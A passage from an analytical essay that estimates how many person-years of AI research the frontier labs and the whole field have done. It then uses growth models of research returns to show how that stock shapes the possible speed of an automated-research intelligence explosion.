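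The low end of Lifland's range is harder to justify. The three labs would do fewer than 1,000 person-years of research only if less than a tenth of their staff were researchers. But a narrow reading of "relevant" could justify a lower number. DeepMind and OpenAI both have robotics teams, for example, whose work may contribute nothing to the next language model. Several hundred is believable if we count only the people who design and train the leading general-purpose models.

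The estimate is also out of date, because the labs have grown. By the end of September 2026 Anthropic had 5,300 employees, and OpenAI would have had about 6,600 if its hiring was on schedule. DeepMind would have had about 9,400 if it kept growing 1.4-fold a year. If a quarter of the combined 21,300 employees were researchers, the three labs would have about 5,300 researchers, twice the figure for mid-2025. They would have 2,100 if the share were one tenth, and 10,700 if it were one half. These figures leave out whatever research AI agents already do inside the labs.

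AI labour equivalent to two million researchers would provide 15 times the research flow of the whole field and nearly 380 times that of the three labs.

### How much research have the labs done so far?

Anthropic is the best lab for a worked example because its headcounts are the most complete. Seven people founded the company in 2021, and its later headcounts are in the growth table. Suppose its staff grew at a constant percentage rate between known headcounts. If a company grows this way from A to B employees over T years, its staff work T × (B − A) / ln(B/A) person-years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Anthropic grew from 300 to 940 people in 2024, which gives 640 / 1.142, or about 560 person-years. Suppose also that a quarter of this work was research.

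| Period | Staff at start and end | Person-years, all staff | Person-years of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | 7 to 85 | 62 | 16 |
| 2023 | 85 to 300 | 170 | 43 |
| 2024 | 300 to 940 | 560 | 140 |
| January 2025 to September 2026 | 940 to 5,300 | 4,410 | 1,100 |
| Total | | about 5,200 | about 1,300 |

Anthropic's research stock would then be about 1,300 person-years. Roughly 89% of it dates from the two years to September 2026, and 65% from the last twelve months of that period. These percentages would be the same for any constant share, not just a quarter, because the share cancels out.

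If the share of Anthropic's staff who are researchers has fallen, its stock of research would be somewhat older. Suppose that 60% of the staff were researchers until the end of 2023, 45% in 2024 and 20% since then. The total would barely change, at about 1,270 person-years, and 77% of it would still have been done in the last two years, since the autumn of 2024.

By the same method, OpenAI's staff have worked roughly 9,300 person-years and DeepMind's roughly 28,000. With Anthropic's 5,200, the total is about 42,500. The DeepMind figure assumes that the lab always grew 1.4-fold a year, which is doubtful because it merged with Google Brain, another Google research group. If a quarter of all this work was research, the three labs' research stock would be about 10,600 person-years, nearly 60% of it from the last two years. If the share was half at DeepMind, which is plausible for a lab with few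 salespeople, and a quarter at the other two, the stock would be about 17,600.

DeepMind accounts for most of the older research because it is the oldest of the three labs and has grown most slowly. Its staff figures are also the least reliable, so a good history of its headcount would improve the estimate more than further detail about Anthropic. If the lower figure of 10,600 person-years is right, the three labs would double their accumulated research in two years without hiring anyone else.

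## How many person-years of AI research have been done since 1956?

By the end of 2025, AI researchers worldwide had probably done about a million person-years of research, though the figure could be as low as 400,000 or as high as 3 million. Nobody recorded the size of the field year by year, so every estimate depends on a guess about how fast it grew. Most of the research is recent, with about half done in the last eight years even if the field grew slowly.

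### AI as a tenth of computer science

Muehlhauser and Sinick (2014) made an early attempt to measure the field's history in a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They compared AI with computer science as a whole, partly because a ratio is more reliable than a count. A database that misses half of all AI papers probably misses a similar share of other computer science papers, so the two errors largely cancel out in the ratio.

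By most of their measures, AI was roughly a tenth of computer science. It had about 10% of the publications, 8% of the journals, 10% of the leading conferences and six of the 46 Turing Awards, the highest prize in computing. It also received about 9% of the US National Science Foundation's computer science funding, assuming that one of the three programmes in the relevant division got a third of its money. Including machine learning, computer vision and language processing raised the share of publications to about 20%. The database also listed 63% as many organisations for AI as for all of computer science, a figure far above the other measures, which Sinick called a puzzle.

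According to the survey, the number of AI publications at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995 (at least 15% a year), and then grew by about 50% every five years until 2010 (about 8% a year). These rates imply that the field published more than 200 times as many papers a year in 2010 as in 1965. Muehlhauser and Sinick did not estimate how fast the number of researchers grew, because they had not studied the question in enough depth.

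Paper counts are an imperfect measure of how many researchers there are. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (Blackburn, McKinley and Xie, 2019) found that, at conferences sponsored by the Association for Computing Machinery, the number of papers grew by 9.3% a year between 1990 and 2012, while the number of authors grew by 10.6% a year. If AI followed the same pattern, its workforce grew slightly faster than its output of papers.

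### A model of every year since 1956

The only published estimate of the total comes from niplav's model. It assumes that the world had four or five AI researchers for each of the 10 to 12 people who attended the Dartmouth workshop, which gives 40 to 60 in 1956. The number then grows by 8–15% a year in normal times and by 15–40% a year from 2012, when deep learning took off. In two AI winters, periods when funding and interest fell, the yearly change is between −5% and +10%.

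niplav wrote the model in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with uncertain numbers. It draws many combinations of inputs from these ranges and reports how the results are spread. The first version, written by hand, gave 380,000 to 6.3 million person-years, with a mean of 1.5 million. niplav then used AI tools to add the winters and other changes, and the revised version gave 150,000 to 5.4 million, with a mean of 1.7 million.

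The table works through the revised model with a value from the middle of each range, starting from 49 researchers in 1956.

| Period | Growth per year | Researchers at the end | Person-years in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1973 | 11% | 310 | 2,600 |
| 1974–1980 (first winter) | 2% | 390 | 2,600 |
| 1981–1986 | 11% | 750 | 3,500 |
| 1987–1993 (second winter) | 2% | 960 | 6,300 |
| 1994–2011 | 11% | 6,700 | 56,000 |
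| 2012–2025 | 27% | 166,000 | 755,000 |
| Total | | | about 830,000 |

More than 90% of the total comes from the last row. The first 38 years together contribute about 15,000 person-years, less than 2%.

The table corrects a mistake in the code, which uses the formula for the years between the winters for 1994 to 2011 as well. That formula leaves out the second winter, so the number of researchers jumps from about 960 in 1993 to 1,790 in 1994. It then falls by a third, from 11,300 in 2011 to 7,500 in 2012, just as the deep learning boom begins. Without the correction, the total would be about 860,000, a difference of only 4%.

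The gap between the middle estimate of 830,000 and niplav's mean of 1.7 million is much larger, and it comes from compound growth. If growth since 2012 was 15% a year and the other inputs keep their middle values, the total is about 375,000 person-years. If growth was 40%, the total is 2.1 million. The fast case is 1.3 million above the middle estimate and the slow case is only 450,000 below it, so the average of many such cases is well above the middle estimate. Cases in which all the growth rates are high raise the average further. This may also be why niplav's revision lowered both ends of the range and still raised the mean.

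The median is therefore a better summary than the mean. niplav does not report the median, but it should be near the geometric mean of the two ends of the range, √(150,000 × 5.4 million) = 900,000, which is close to the recalculated total.

The model is most sensitive to the growth rate in normal times before 2012, because that rate applies to 44 of the 69 years. Raising it by one percentage point, from 11.4% to 12.4%, increases the total by nearly half. The number of early researchers matters only because the model projects all later numbers from it.

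The model's total also depends on its AI winters, but there is little sign of them in the publication data. Sinick's series at least doubled every five years throughout the period that includes both winters. *A brief network analysis of Artificial Intelligence publication* (2013) also found steady exponential growth in AI papers in the database of the IEEE, an engineering society, with little effect from events in the field's history. Without winters, the model's total would be about 2.3 million. But papers grew by only about 8% a year after 1995, compared with the model's 11%. Using the slower rate from 1995 until 2012 as well brings the total back down to about 1.5 million.

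### Does the model fit the number of researchers?

The model's estimate of 166,000 researchers in 2025 is reasonably close to the current worldwide estimate of 133,000 full-time equivalents, which could be anywhere from 70,000 to 290,000. Some of this agreement is luck, because niplav's inputs give a 90% interval of about 20,000 to 1.3 million researchers in 2025.

Data for earlier years partly agree with the model, which estimates that there were about 40,000 researchers in 2019. *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses a dataset with nearly 54,000 AI authors in that year, which is roughly consistent, since many authors do research only part of the time. But the same dataset has just 194 authors in 2000, compared with about 2,000 in the model. The dataset probably covers the older literature poorly, so growth rates calculated from it would be far too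 high. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) counted 46,097 new authors of AI preprints in 2019 alone, more than the model's total for that year. Some of these people had presumably worked in AI for years without posting a preprint, and others contributed to one paper and left.

The number of computer science authors provides a rougher check on the model's estimate for 2020. DBLP, a large catalogue of computer science papers, then listed about 2.6 million authors, more than a fifth of whom published that year, according to *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022). That is at least 515,000 active authors. AI's share of computer science publications was about 10% in Sinick's survey, but Stanford HAI puts it at 40.9% for 2024, using a much broader classification. These shares give between 52,000 and 211,000 AI authors in 2020.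 If each author did as much research then as now, they would be equivalent to about 22,000 to 90,000 full-time researchers, a range that includes the model's estimate of 50,000.

Current counts also make the top of niplav's range look unlikely. If growth followed the pattern in the table, a total of 5.4 million person-years would require about a million full-time researchers in 2025. Even the mean of 1.7 million person-years would require about 340,000, which is above the highest current estimate. The total could still be that large if the field has grown more slowly since 2012 than niplav assumes, because more of the work would then have been done in earlier years.

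### Working backwards from the present

Since most of the research is recent, working backwards from today's workforce makes more sense than starting with a few dozen people in 1956. This requires only the current research flow, F, and the growth rate, g.

Suppose that the flow has always grown at the same continuous rate. It was then F × e^(−gs) person-years per year s years ago. Adding up all past years gives

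research stock = F / g.

The share of the stock that is more than T years old is e^(−gT). Half of the research is therefore more than ln(2)/g ≈ 0.69/g years old, which is also the time the flow takes to double.

In the model's mid-range estimate, the number of AI researchers has grown by 27% a year since 2012, or a continuous rate of about 24%. At that rate, total research to date is about 4.2 times the current annual amount (1 / 0.24), and half of it was done in the last 2.9 years. With the model's 166,000 researchers, this gives about 690,000 person-years.

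The table's total of 830,000 is higher for two reasons. The model adds up whole years, as if the field had its 2025 workforce all year, which raises the multiple from 4.2 to 4.7. The field also grew more slowly before 2012, so it had accumulated about 43,000 more person-years by then than steady 27% growth would imply. Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty about the growth rate.

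Derek de Solla Price noticed the same effect in science as a whole. On the first page of *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he wrote that 80 to 90% of all scientists who had ever lived were still alive. This follows from his finding that the number of scientists doubled about every 15 years. If scientists live for 45 years after they start work, the total who have ever lived doubles three times in that period, so one eighth started earlier and have died, and the other 87.5% are alive. Price also wrote, in a passage quoted by Today in Science History, that most of the scientific work done by the end of a young scientist's career would have taken place during that career.

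The observation has held up well. Gastfriend, in *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, collected figures on doctorates from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, India and China. Growth had slowed slightly since 1961, to one doubling every 18 years. Assuming that scientists finish their doctorates at 27 and die at 80, Gastfriend calculated that 90% of all scientists who ever lived were still alive. The early figures for most of the countries are extrapolations, but they are too small to make much difference. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, still give Price's figure of 80 to 90%.

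AI research has grown so fast that most of it was done in much less time than a single career. At a continuous growth rate of 24% a year, 80% of the person-years date from the last seven years and 90% from the last ten, since 2016.

However, the 24% comes from niplav's guess about growth since 2012. The next table applies the rule to the current flow of 133,000 person-years, using growth rates from several sources. The arXiv rate comes from the author counts by Li, Niu and colleagues.

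| Source of the growth rate | Growth per year | Research stock (person-years) | Half of it dates from the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2013–2024 (Stanford HAI) | 8.8% | 1.6 million | 8.2 years |
| Computer science authors at ACM conferences, 1990–2012 (Blackburn and colleagues) | 10.6% | 1.3 million | 6.9 years |
| Computer science authors on arXiv, 2021–2025 (Li, Niu and colleagues) | 19% | 780,000 | 4.1 years |
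| niplav's mid-range growth since 2012 | 27% | 560,000 | 2.9 years |

The first rate probably underestimates growth in the number of researchers, because the number of authors per paper has increased. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) reports that the average AI paper had 2.1 authors in 1990 and 4.2 in 2021, while the share of single-author papers fell from 31% to 3%. Some of this increase may reflect more generous credit rather than more work. The arXiv rate is probably too high, since many people who joined the site had already published elsewhere. No direct evidence supports niplav's 27%, which is higher than the growth rate of either measure of authors in the table.

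If the number of AI researchers has grown by between 10.6% and 19% a year, they have done 780,000 to 1.3 million person-years of research since 1956, so a million is a reasonable central estimate. The size of the current workforce is also uncertain. With 70,000 full-time researchers and the faster growth rate, the total would be about 410,000 person-years. With 290,000 researchers and the slower rate, it would be 2.9 million. To reach either extreme, the central estimates of workforce size and growth would both have to be wrong in ways that push the total in the same direction.

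### Checking the total against published papers

We can check the total separately by calculating how much work it implies per paper. The result depends on which papers we count.

The narrowest collection, in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), contains 106,622 papers from 13 of the most selective conferences between 2000 and 2024. Zhou and colleagues counted 496,577 papers from 41 conferences and 139 journals between 1990 and 2021, excluding workshop papers and papers without abstracts. By January 2019 WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, had counted more than 1.6 million scientific publications on AI since the 1950s.

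niplav's model fits the middle count well. With the code corrected, it has about 334,000 person-years of research between 1990 and 2021. This is two thirds of a year for each of the 496,577 papers, or eight months of one person's full-time work, which is plausible for a paper in a reviewed journal or conference.

The model fits the broad count badly. It has only about 190,000 person-years up to the end of 2018, or six weeks of work for each of WIPO's 1.6 million publications, which seems far too little. In 2012, the most prolific 1% of authors in Blackburn and colleagues' data were credited with about 1.8 papers each, when credit for each paper was split equally among its authors. Even they would have needed more than six months per paper if they worked full time and published nothing elsewhere. Either the model has too few researchers before 2019, or much of the literature WIPO counted is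 not AI research in the narrow sense. Both are probably true, since a broad search also finds papers that apply known methods to medicine or engineering.

The number of papers can also give an estimate of the total that does not depend on niplav's starting point. Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. If output grew at a constant rate from 2013 to 2025, researchers published 1.5 million papers from 2019 to 2025. Adding these to WIPO's count gives about 3.1 million papers since the 1950s, although the two databases define AI differently.

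To convert papers into labour, we can divide the person-years of research that authors currently do each year, about 99,000 without unpublished work in companies, by the 258,000 publications of 2024. This gives 0.38 person-years per paper, or about four and a half months. If every paper since the 1950s took that long, the total would be about 1.2 million person-years. If papers before 2019 took only half as long, because they had fewer authors, it would be about 900,000. Unpublished company research might add about 100,000. The result is again roughly a million, but it is only partly independent of the earlier estimate, because both use the same figure for how much research authors do today.

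The count of papers may be too low, because databases such as the one behind Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) miss many Chinese journals. The true number of person-years would be larger if the missing papers were written by people who are also missing from the count of current researchers.

Paper counts also suggest that less of the research is recent than in niplav's model. In the corrected model, 77% of all AI research was done from 2019 to 2025. About half of the 3.1 million papers date from those seven years. If older papers took half as much work, those years account for about two thirds of the labour.

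## Why does the amount of past research affect the speed of take-off?

Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries in a field first, so AI systems that took over the research would be left with the harder ones. The early arguments about an intelligence explosion largely left open how much work these harder discoveries would take.

### Early arguments about an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) makes explicit a step that Good left implicit: the better machine can then design a still better one, and so on. This is a reason to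 expect improvement, but not to expect it to be fast. If each machine took a thousand times as much design work as the one before, the process would soon become very slow.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put this trade-off into an equation. A reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 6*, gives it as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

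Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Humans supply most of the effort at first. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it, so the effort grows as the system improves. Bostrom thought a take-off was more likely to last between minutes and years than decades. But he did not define intelligence in a way that anyone could measure, so nobody can estimate recalcitrance from data.

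The economist Robin Hanson has doubted this scenario since at least 2008, when he debated it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In Hanson's later description, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes, a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds a big innovation in AI software, which quickly leads to several more. Soon its one AI system is better at innovation than the rest of the world combined. Hanson asks how that could happen when the rest of the world is already innovating as hard as it can. He thinks intelligence is skill at a great many mental tasks, so a system becomes more intelligent through thousands of detailed improvements rather than one insight. In his nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference.

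Part of this objection depends on the project being small. If the world has done a million person-years of AI research, ten people with one clever machine have little chance of outdoing it, but an AI lab could run enough copies of an automated researcher to do more research per year than the whole human field. Hanson's point about details is harder to answer. If progress consists of thousands of small improvements, automated researchers still have to find them, and someone has to estimate how much work that takes.

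AI developers take the possibility of an explosion seriously. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) plans on the assumption that automated research could plausibly start a runaway feedback loop, which would leave very little time to notice and fix problems. It bases this assumption on economists' models of growth.

### A growth model of research

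The economist Charles Jones published the standard model in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is the research flow. The constant δ converts research into progress, and its value depends only on the units.

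The duplication parameter λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat one another's work.

Dividing both sides by A gives the technology's percentage growth rate, δ · R^λ / A^β, which makes idea difficulty, β (beta), easier to understand. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers could keep the technology growing by the same percentage for ever. If β is 1, the growth rate they achieve halves each time the technology doubles.

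Computer chips show what β means in practice. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, a pattern known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) calculates that each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Chip density grew by a steady 35% a year, while research productivity, the growth rate per researcher, fell by 6.8% a year.

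For growth to stay steady in the model, R^λ must rise as fast as A^β. If λ is 1, this means 6.8% = β × 35%, so β is about 0.19. Each doubling of chip density took about 14% more researchers than the last, so the number of researchers needed rose 18-fold in a little over four decades.

Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity almost everywhere they looked. In research on crop yields, it fell by about 5% a year. Research effort in the American economy as a whole has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet the economy's productivity now grows more slowly than it did then.

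An intelligence explosion may still be possible despite these results, depending on the size of the decline. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short critical comment on the paper, counts 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, which make today's chips about 32 million times as dense. That increase is far larger than the 18-fold rise in the number of researchers.

If every doubling of chip density also doubled the labour available to improve chips, an extra 14% of work for each doubling would hardly matter. Ord describes a simple model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI systems do the research behind Moore's law and run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year and the one after that six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If each doubling took 14% more work than the last, it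 would take 57% as long instead of half as long, and infinite speed would arrive only eight months later. Neither version is a forecast, because chip factories are expensive and take years to build.

### From research flow to research stock

The equation uses the research flow, but solving it shows that the level of technology depends on the research stock. Multiplying both sides by A^(β−1) gives

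A^(β−1) · dA/dt = δ · R^λ.

The left side is the rate of change of A^β / β. Adding up both sides from time 0 to time t therefore gives

A(t)^β = A(0)^β + βδ ∫ R^λ dt.

If λ is 1, the integral is the number of person-years of research since time 0. Suppose time 0 is the beginning of the field, when the technology was so primitive that A(0)^β is negligible. Then A^β is proportional to the research stock, C, and A is proportional to C^(1/β).

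The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the research stock doubles. Doubling the research stock, C, multiplies software efficiency, A, by 2^(1/β), which is 1/β doublings, so r = 1/β. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work and the research flow grows steadily, r = λ/β. If r = 1, a field must do as much research again as it has done in its whole history to double its software efficiency.

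For chips, r is about 5. For the whole economy it seems to be below 1, because income per person has grown more slowly than research effort. The same model can therefore describe very different technologies, and we need to measure r for AI software to know whether it is more like chips or the whole economy.

The letter r has two meanings in this literature. Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, the power of A in the feedback equation. Under both definitions, r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either one shows whether progress accelerates. But the values are not interchangeable. The chip figures give an r of about 5 under the definition used here and 1.8 under Ord's.

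Forethought gives several reasons to expect a fixed number of efficiency doublings for each doubling of the stock of past research. People find the easier ideas first, and a typical idea improves software by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. Many industries also have experience curves, in which the cost of a product falls by a similar percentage each time total production to date doubles. This pattern has held for decades for solar panels and transistors, but much of the gain may come from practice in production instead of research. Forethought accepts that the evidence is mostly indirect and that some other relationship might fit AI better.

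### When AI systems do the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, the amount of compute is fixed and λ is 1. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. The research flow is therefore proportional to A, which is proportional to C^r. If the stock is C0 and the automated flow is F0 when the take-off begins, then

dC/dt = F0 · (C/C0)^r.

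Forethought uses a toy example to show that this feedback loop can slow down or speed up. One AI system writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, because the work triples while the workforce only doubles. If each takes 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and then about 1.1 months. If this second pattern continued forever, there would be infinitely many doublings within eight months.

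Doublings of efficiency come at a steady pace if each takes twice as much work as the one before, which corresponds to r = 1. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 63% as long with r = 3 and 35% longer with r = 0.7. Progress could still be fast for a while with r = 0.7. Forethought calculates that if the first doubling took a month, software would improve about 30-fold within a year.

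The equation for C has an exact solution. The time the stock takes to grow from C0 to C is

t = (C0/F0) · [1 − (C/C0)^(1−r)] / (r − 1),

or (C0/F0) · ln(C/C0) if r is exactly 1. The ratio C0/F0 is the time the automated researchers would need to match all past research if they never got any faster. The next table uses it as the unit of time.

| Returns to research (r) | Research stock doubles | Software improves about 1,000-fold | Model diverges |
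|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 23 | never |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 6.9 | never |
| 1.2 | 0.65 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

The value of r hardly affects the first doubling of the stock, which takes between 0.65 and 0.75 times C0/F0 in all three cases. But a 1,000-fold improvement in software takes almost seven times as long with r = 0.8 as with r = 1.2. For a given r, the initial speed therefore depends on C0/F0, the stock divided by the flow, and r determines whether progress then accelerates.

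If r is above 1, the solution reaches infinity after a finite time, C0/((r − 1) · F0). This time is very sensitive to r when r is close to 1. It is ten times C0/F0 when r = 1.1, five times C0/F0 when r = 1.2, and equal to C0/F0 when r = 2.

As an example, take an automated flow of 100,000 researcher-equivalents and r = 1.2.

| Research stock at the start (person-years) | C0/F0 | Stock doubles after | Model diverges after |
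|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 years | 24 days | 6 months |
| 1 million | 10 years | 6.5 years | 50 years |
| 1.7 million | 17 years | 11 years | 85 years |

The same AI labour could produce a take-off within a year or within a human lifetime, depending only on the size of the stock of past research. Most of the visible change would come well before the date of divergence. With r = 1.2, software improves 64-fold in the first half of the time before that date, and another 64-fold in half of the remaining time. The first 64-fold improvement would take three months with the smallest stock and more than 42 years with the largest.

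### Why stock, flow and growth rate must cover the same people

The smallest stock in the table is roughly that of the three largest frontier labs, and the largest is niplav's mean estimate for the whole field since 1956. The 170-fold difference between their take-off lengths is misleading, because the table assumes the same AI output for both. An output of 100,000 researcher-equivalents is about 19 times the research flow of the three labs (5,300 person-years a year), but less than that of the whole field (133,000). The model also ignores human researchers, who would presumably carry on working, so the 85-year result describes a world in which AI has replaced the field and does less research than the field does now.

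It is fairer to multiply each population's research flow by the same factor. If AI raises each flow 20-fold, C0/F0 is about five weeks for the three labs, which have a stock of 10,600 person-years, and four and a half months for the whole field, which has a stock of a million. The gap narrows to less than fourfold. It remains because the labs have grown faster, so their stock equals only two years of their current work, compared with seven and a half years for the field.

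The estimate of r must come from the same population of researchers too. When software efficiency and the research stock both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the stock. Suppose, for illustration, that software efficiency doubles once a year, which is a continuous rate of 69%. Counting only the labs' researchers, the stock grows by about 50% a year, so r would be 1.4, whereas counting the whole field, it grows by about 13% a year, so r would be 5.2.

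Mixing the two definitions can produce almost any answer:

| Research stock | Automated flow | r | Model diverges after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs (10,600) | 20 times the labs (106,000) | 1.4, from the labs | 3 months |
| Field (1 million) | 20 times the field (2.66 million) | 5.2, from the field | 1 month |
| Labs (10,600) | 20 times the labs (106,000) | 5.2, from the field | 9 days |
| Field (1 million) | 20 times the labs (106,000) | 1.4, from the labs | 24 years |

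The two consistent combinations in the first two rows give times that differ by a factor of three, while the inconsistent ones range from nine days to 24 years. A larger stock makes each person-year count for less, but it also means that past progress came from effort that grew more slowly, which raises the estimate of r. At the start, these two effects cancel out exactly, so software initially improves 20 times as fast as before the take-off in both consistent cases.

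The speed-up in the rate of research is therefore more informative than either the stock of past research or the AI workforce alone. It is still unclear whether to count only the labs' researchers or the whole field, because the labs also use the field's published work, but much of that work concerns problems they do not need to solve.

Comparing AI labour with the stock of past human research also requires the two to match in quality, but wasted work may not affect the comparison. If half of past research led nowhere, and half of automated research would too, the useful stock and the useful flow are both halved, so their ratio stays the same.

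### What the model leaves out

No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the model must fail before the date when it predicts an infinite value. Forethought expects r to fall as software approaches the best performance that a fixed amount of hardware allows, and to reach zero at that limit. An explosion would begin to slow once r fell below 1. Ord adds that progress might stop much earlier, because the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible software of any kind, and the available training data may contain too little about some subjects. But if the limits are a million times above the starting point, the model could still describe most of the increase well.

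The model also treats improvement as continuous, as if every new idea immediately made all the automated researchers more productive. In practice, a developer has to design, train and test a new system first. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time", and proves that software cannot improve by an infinite amount in a finite time unless the generation time falls towards zero fast enough. Larger improvements per generation don't remove this requirement. If each generation takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and the total of their finite improvements is still finite.

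This objection matters most when the stock is small compared with the flow. In the example with 10,000 person-years, the first doubling of software efficiency takes about 20 days and the twentieth takes two days. If training a new system takes a month, the model predicts progress that is too fast from the first doubling. With 1.7 million person-years, the first doubling takes about nine years, so a month of training would make almost no difference.

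Developers might be able to shorten the loop. In Forethought's example, a lab that made training 30 times more efficient could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to build better systems. Some improvements, such as better tools around a finished model, need no training. Ord agrees that AI systems could redesign such tools within seconds, but expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate as the loop shortened, then continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once the loop could shrink no further, and finally level off. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

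The argument also assumes that r stays constant, or at least changes slowly. Ord shows that whether growth reaches infinity depends on the relationship between capability and progress at every future level of capability, so measurements over a limited range can neither prove nor rule out an explosion. For example, if progress is proportional to A · log(A), growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. A measured r above 1 is therefore evidence that an explosion could start, but much weaker evidence about how far it would go.

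Tadepalli objects to the standard model's use of a single number for research labour, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, and the same problem arises for many copies of a mediocre AI system. His version of the model separates efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of compute can do on tasks AI has mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, progress stalls on the tasks that still need humans, while if only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough, and whichever improves more slowly limits its speed.

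Finally, the calculations set λ to 1, although very large numbers of automated researchers might duplicate much of one another's work. They also assume that research needs only labour, although experiments need compute too. Both simplifications make take-off faster in the model than it would be in reality with the same stock, flow and r.

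## Has software improved faster than research effort has grown?

AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, but the margin depends on whose effort one counts. Most published estimates of r, the returns to research, lie between 0.8 and 2, and the highest are around 4. A software intelligence explosion can only start if r is above 1, and most of the estimates have ranges that include values both above and below 1.

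### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This equals the doubling time of research effort divided by the doubling time of software efficiency. If efficiency doubles every nine months and the number of researchers doubles every eighteen, r is 2.

The count of researchers is therefore one of the two inputs to r, but only its growth rate matters. Missing half of all researchers every year doesn't change r, but missing a growing share of them understates the growth in effort and so overstates r.

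Tadepalli collects several measurements of how fast software efficiency has improved. The compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, and for image recognition it halved about every nine months. The 95% interval for image recognition runs from 4 to 25 months. That range alone makes r uncertain by a factor of six, and uncertainty about the number of researchers adds to this.

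Dividing the growth rates is only reliable if both quantities have grown steadily for a long time. Suppose a field has had exactly 100 researchers for ten years. Their number has not grown, so division would give an infinite r, however slowly the software improved. But the research stock grew every year, and r should be measured against that growth. Whenever the stock has grown faster than the flow, division gives too high an r.

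### Computer chess, where the data are best

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) finds an example of this error in the history of Stockfish, a leading chess program. The paper converts 255 measurements of Stockfish's playing strength into efficiency by comparing them with the strength the program gains from running on a faster computer. About 99 rating points count as one doubling of efficiency. The paper measures research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where Stockfish's developers try out changes.

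With so many data points, they could fit the whole growth model instead of dividing two averages. The best fit gave an r of 0.83, with a 95% range from 0.53 to 1.12. Efficiency had grown by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the two rates would have given an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

This is the most precise estimate for any kind of software, but it is unclear how well it applies to AI researchers. Fishtest runs experiments, so the number of tests is closer to a measure of compute than of labour. The estimate also comes from a single program, whose efficiency jumped in 2020 when it began to use a small neural network. It is mainly useful for what it shows about method, because the estimates for AI itself rely on much less data and stay close to the results of simple division.

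Erdil and colleagues also applied their method to the American economy, using 67 years of data on productivity and the number of researchers. The two series rose together so closely that they could barely separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. The 67 years gave about as much information as three independent observations. If more researchers do raise productivity, r is about 0.25, but they could not rule out that the number of researchers made no difference. Counts of AI researchers rise just as smoothly and cover a much shorter period.

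### Estimates from authors and papers

For AI and each related field, Erdil and colleagues had only one measurement of progress, its average speed over some period. They measured research effort by counting the different authors in the OpenAlex database who had published on the subject. They started from a broad assumption about r, with a 90% range from 0.03 to 38, and calculated how much the single measurement narrowed it.

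| Field | Period | Efficiency doubles every | r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

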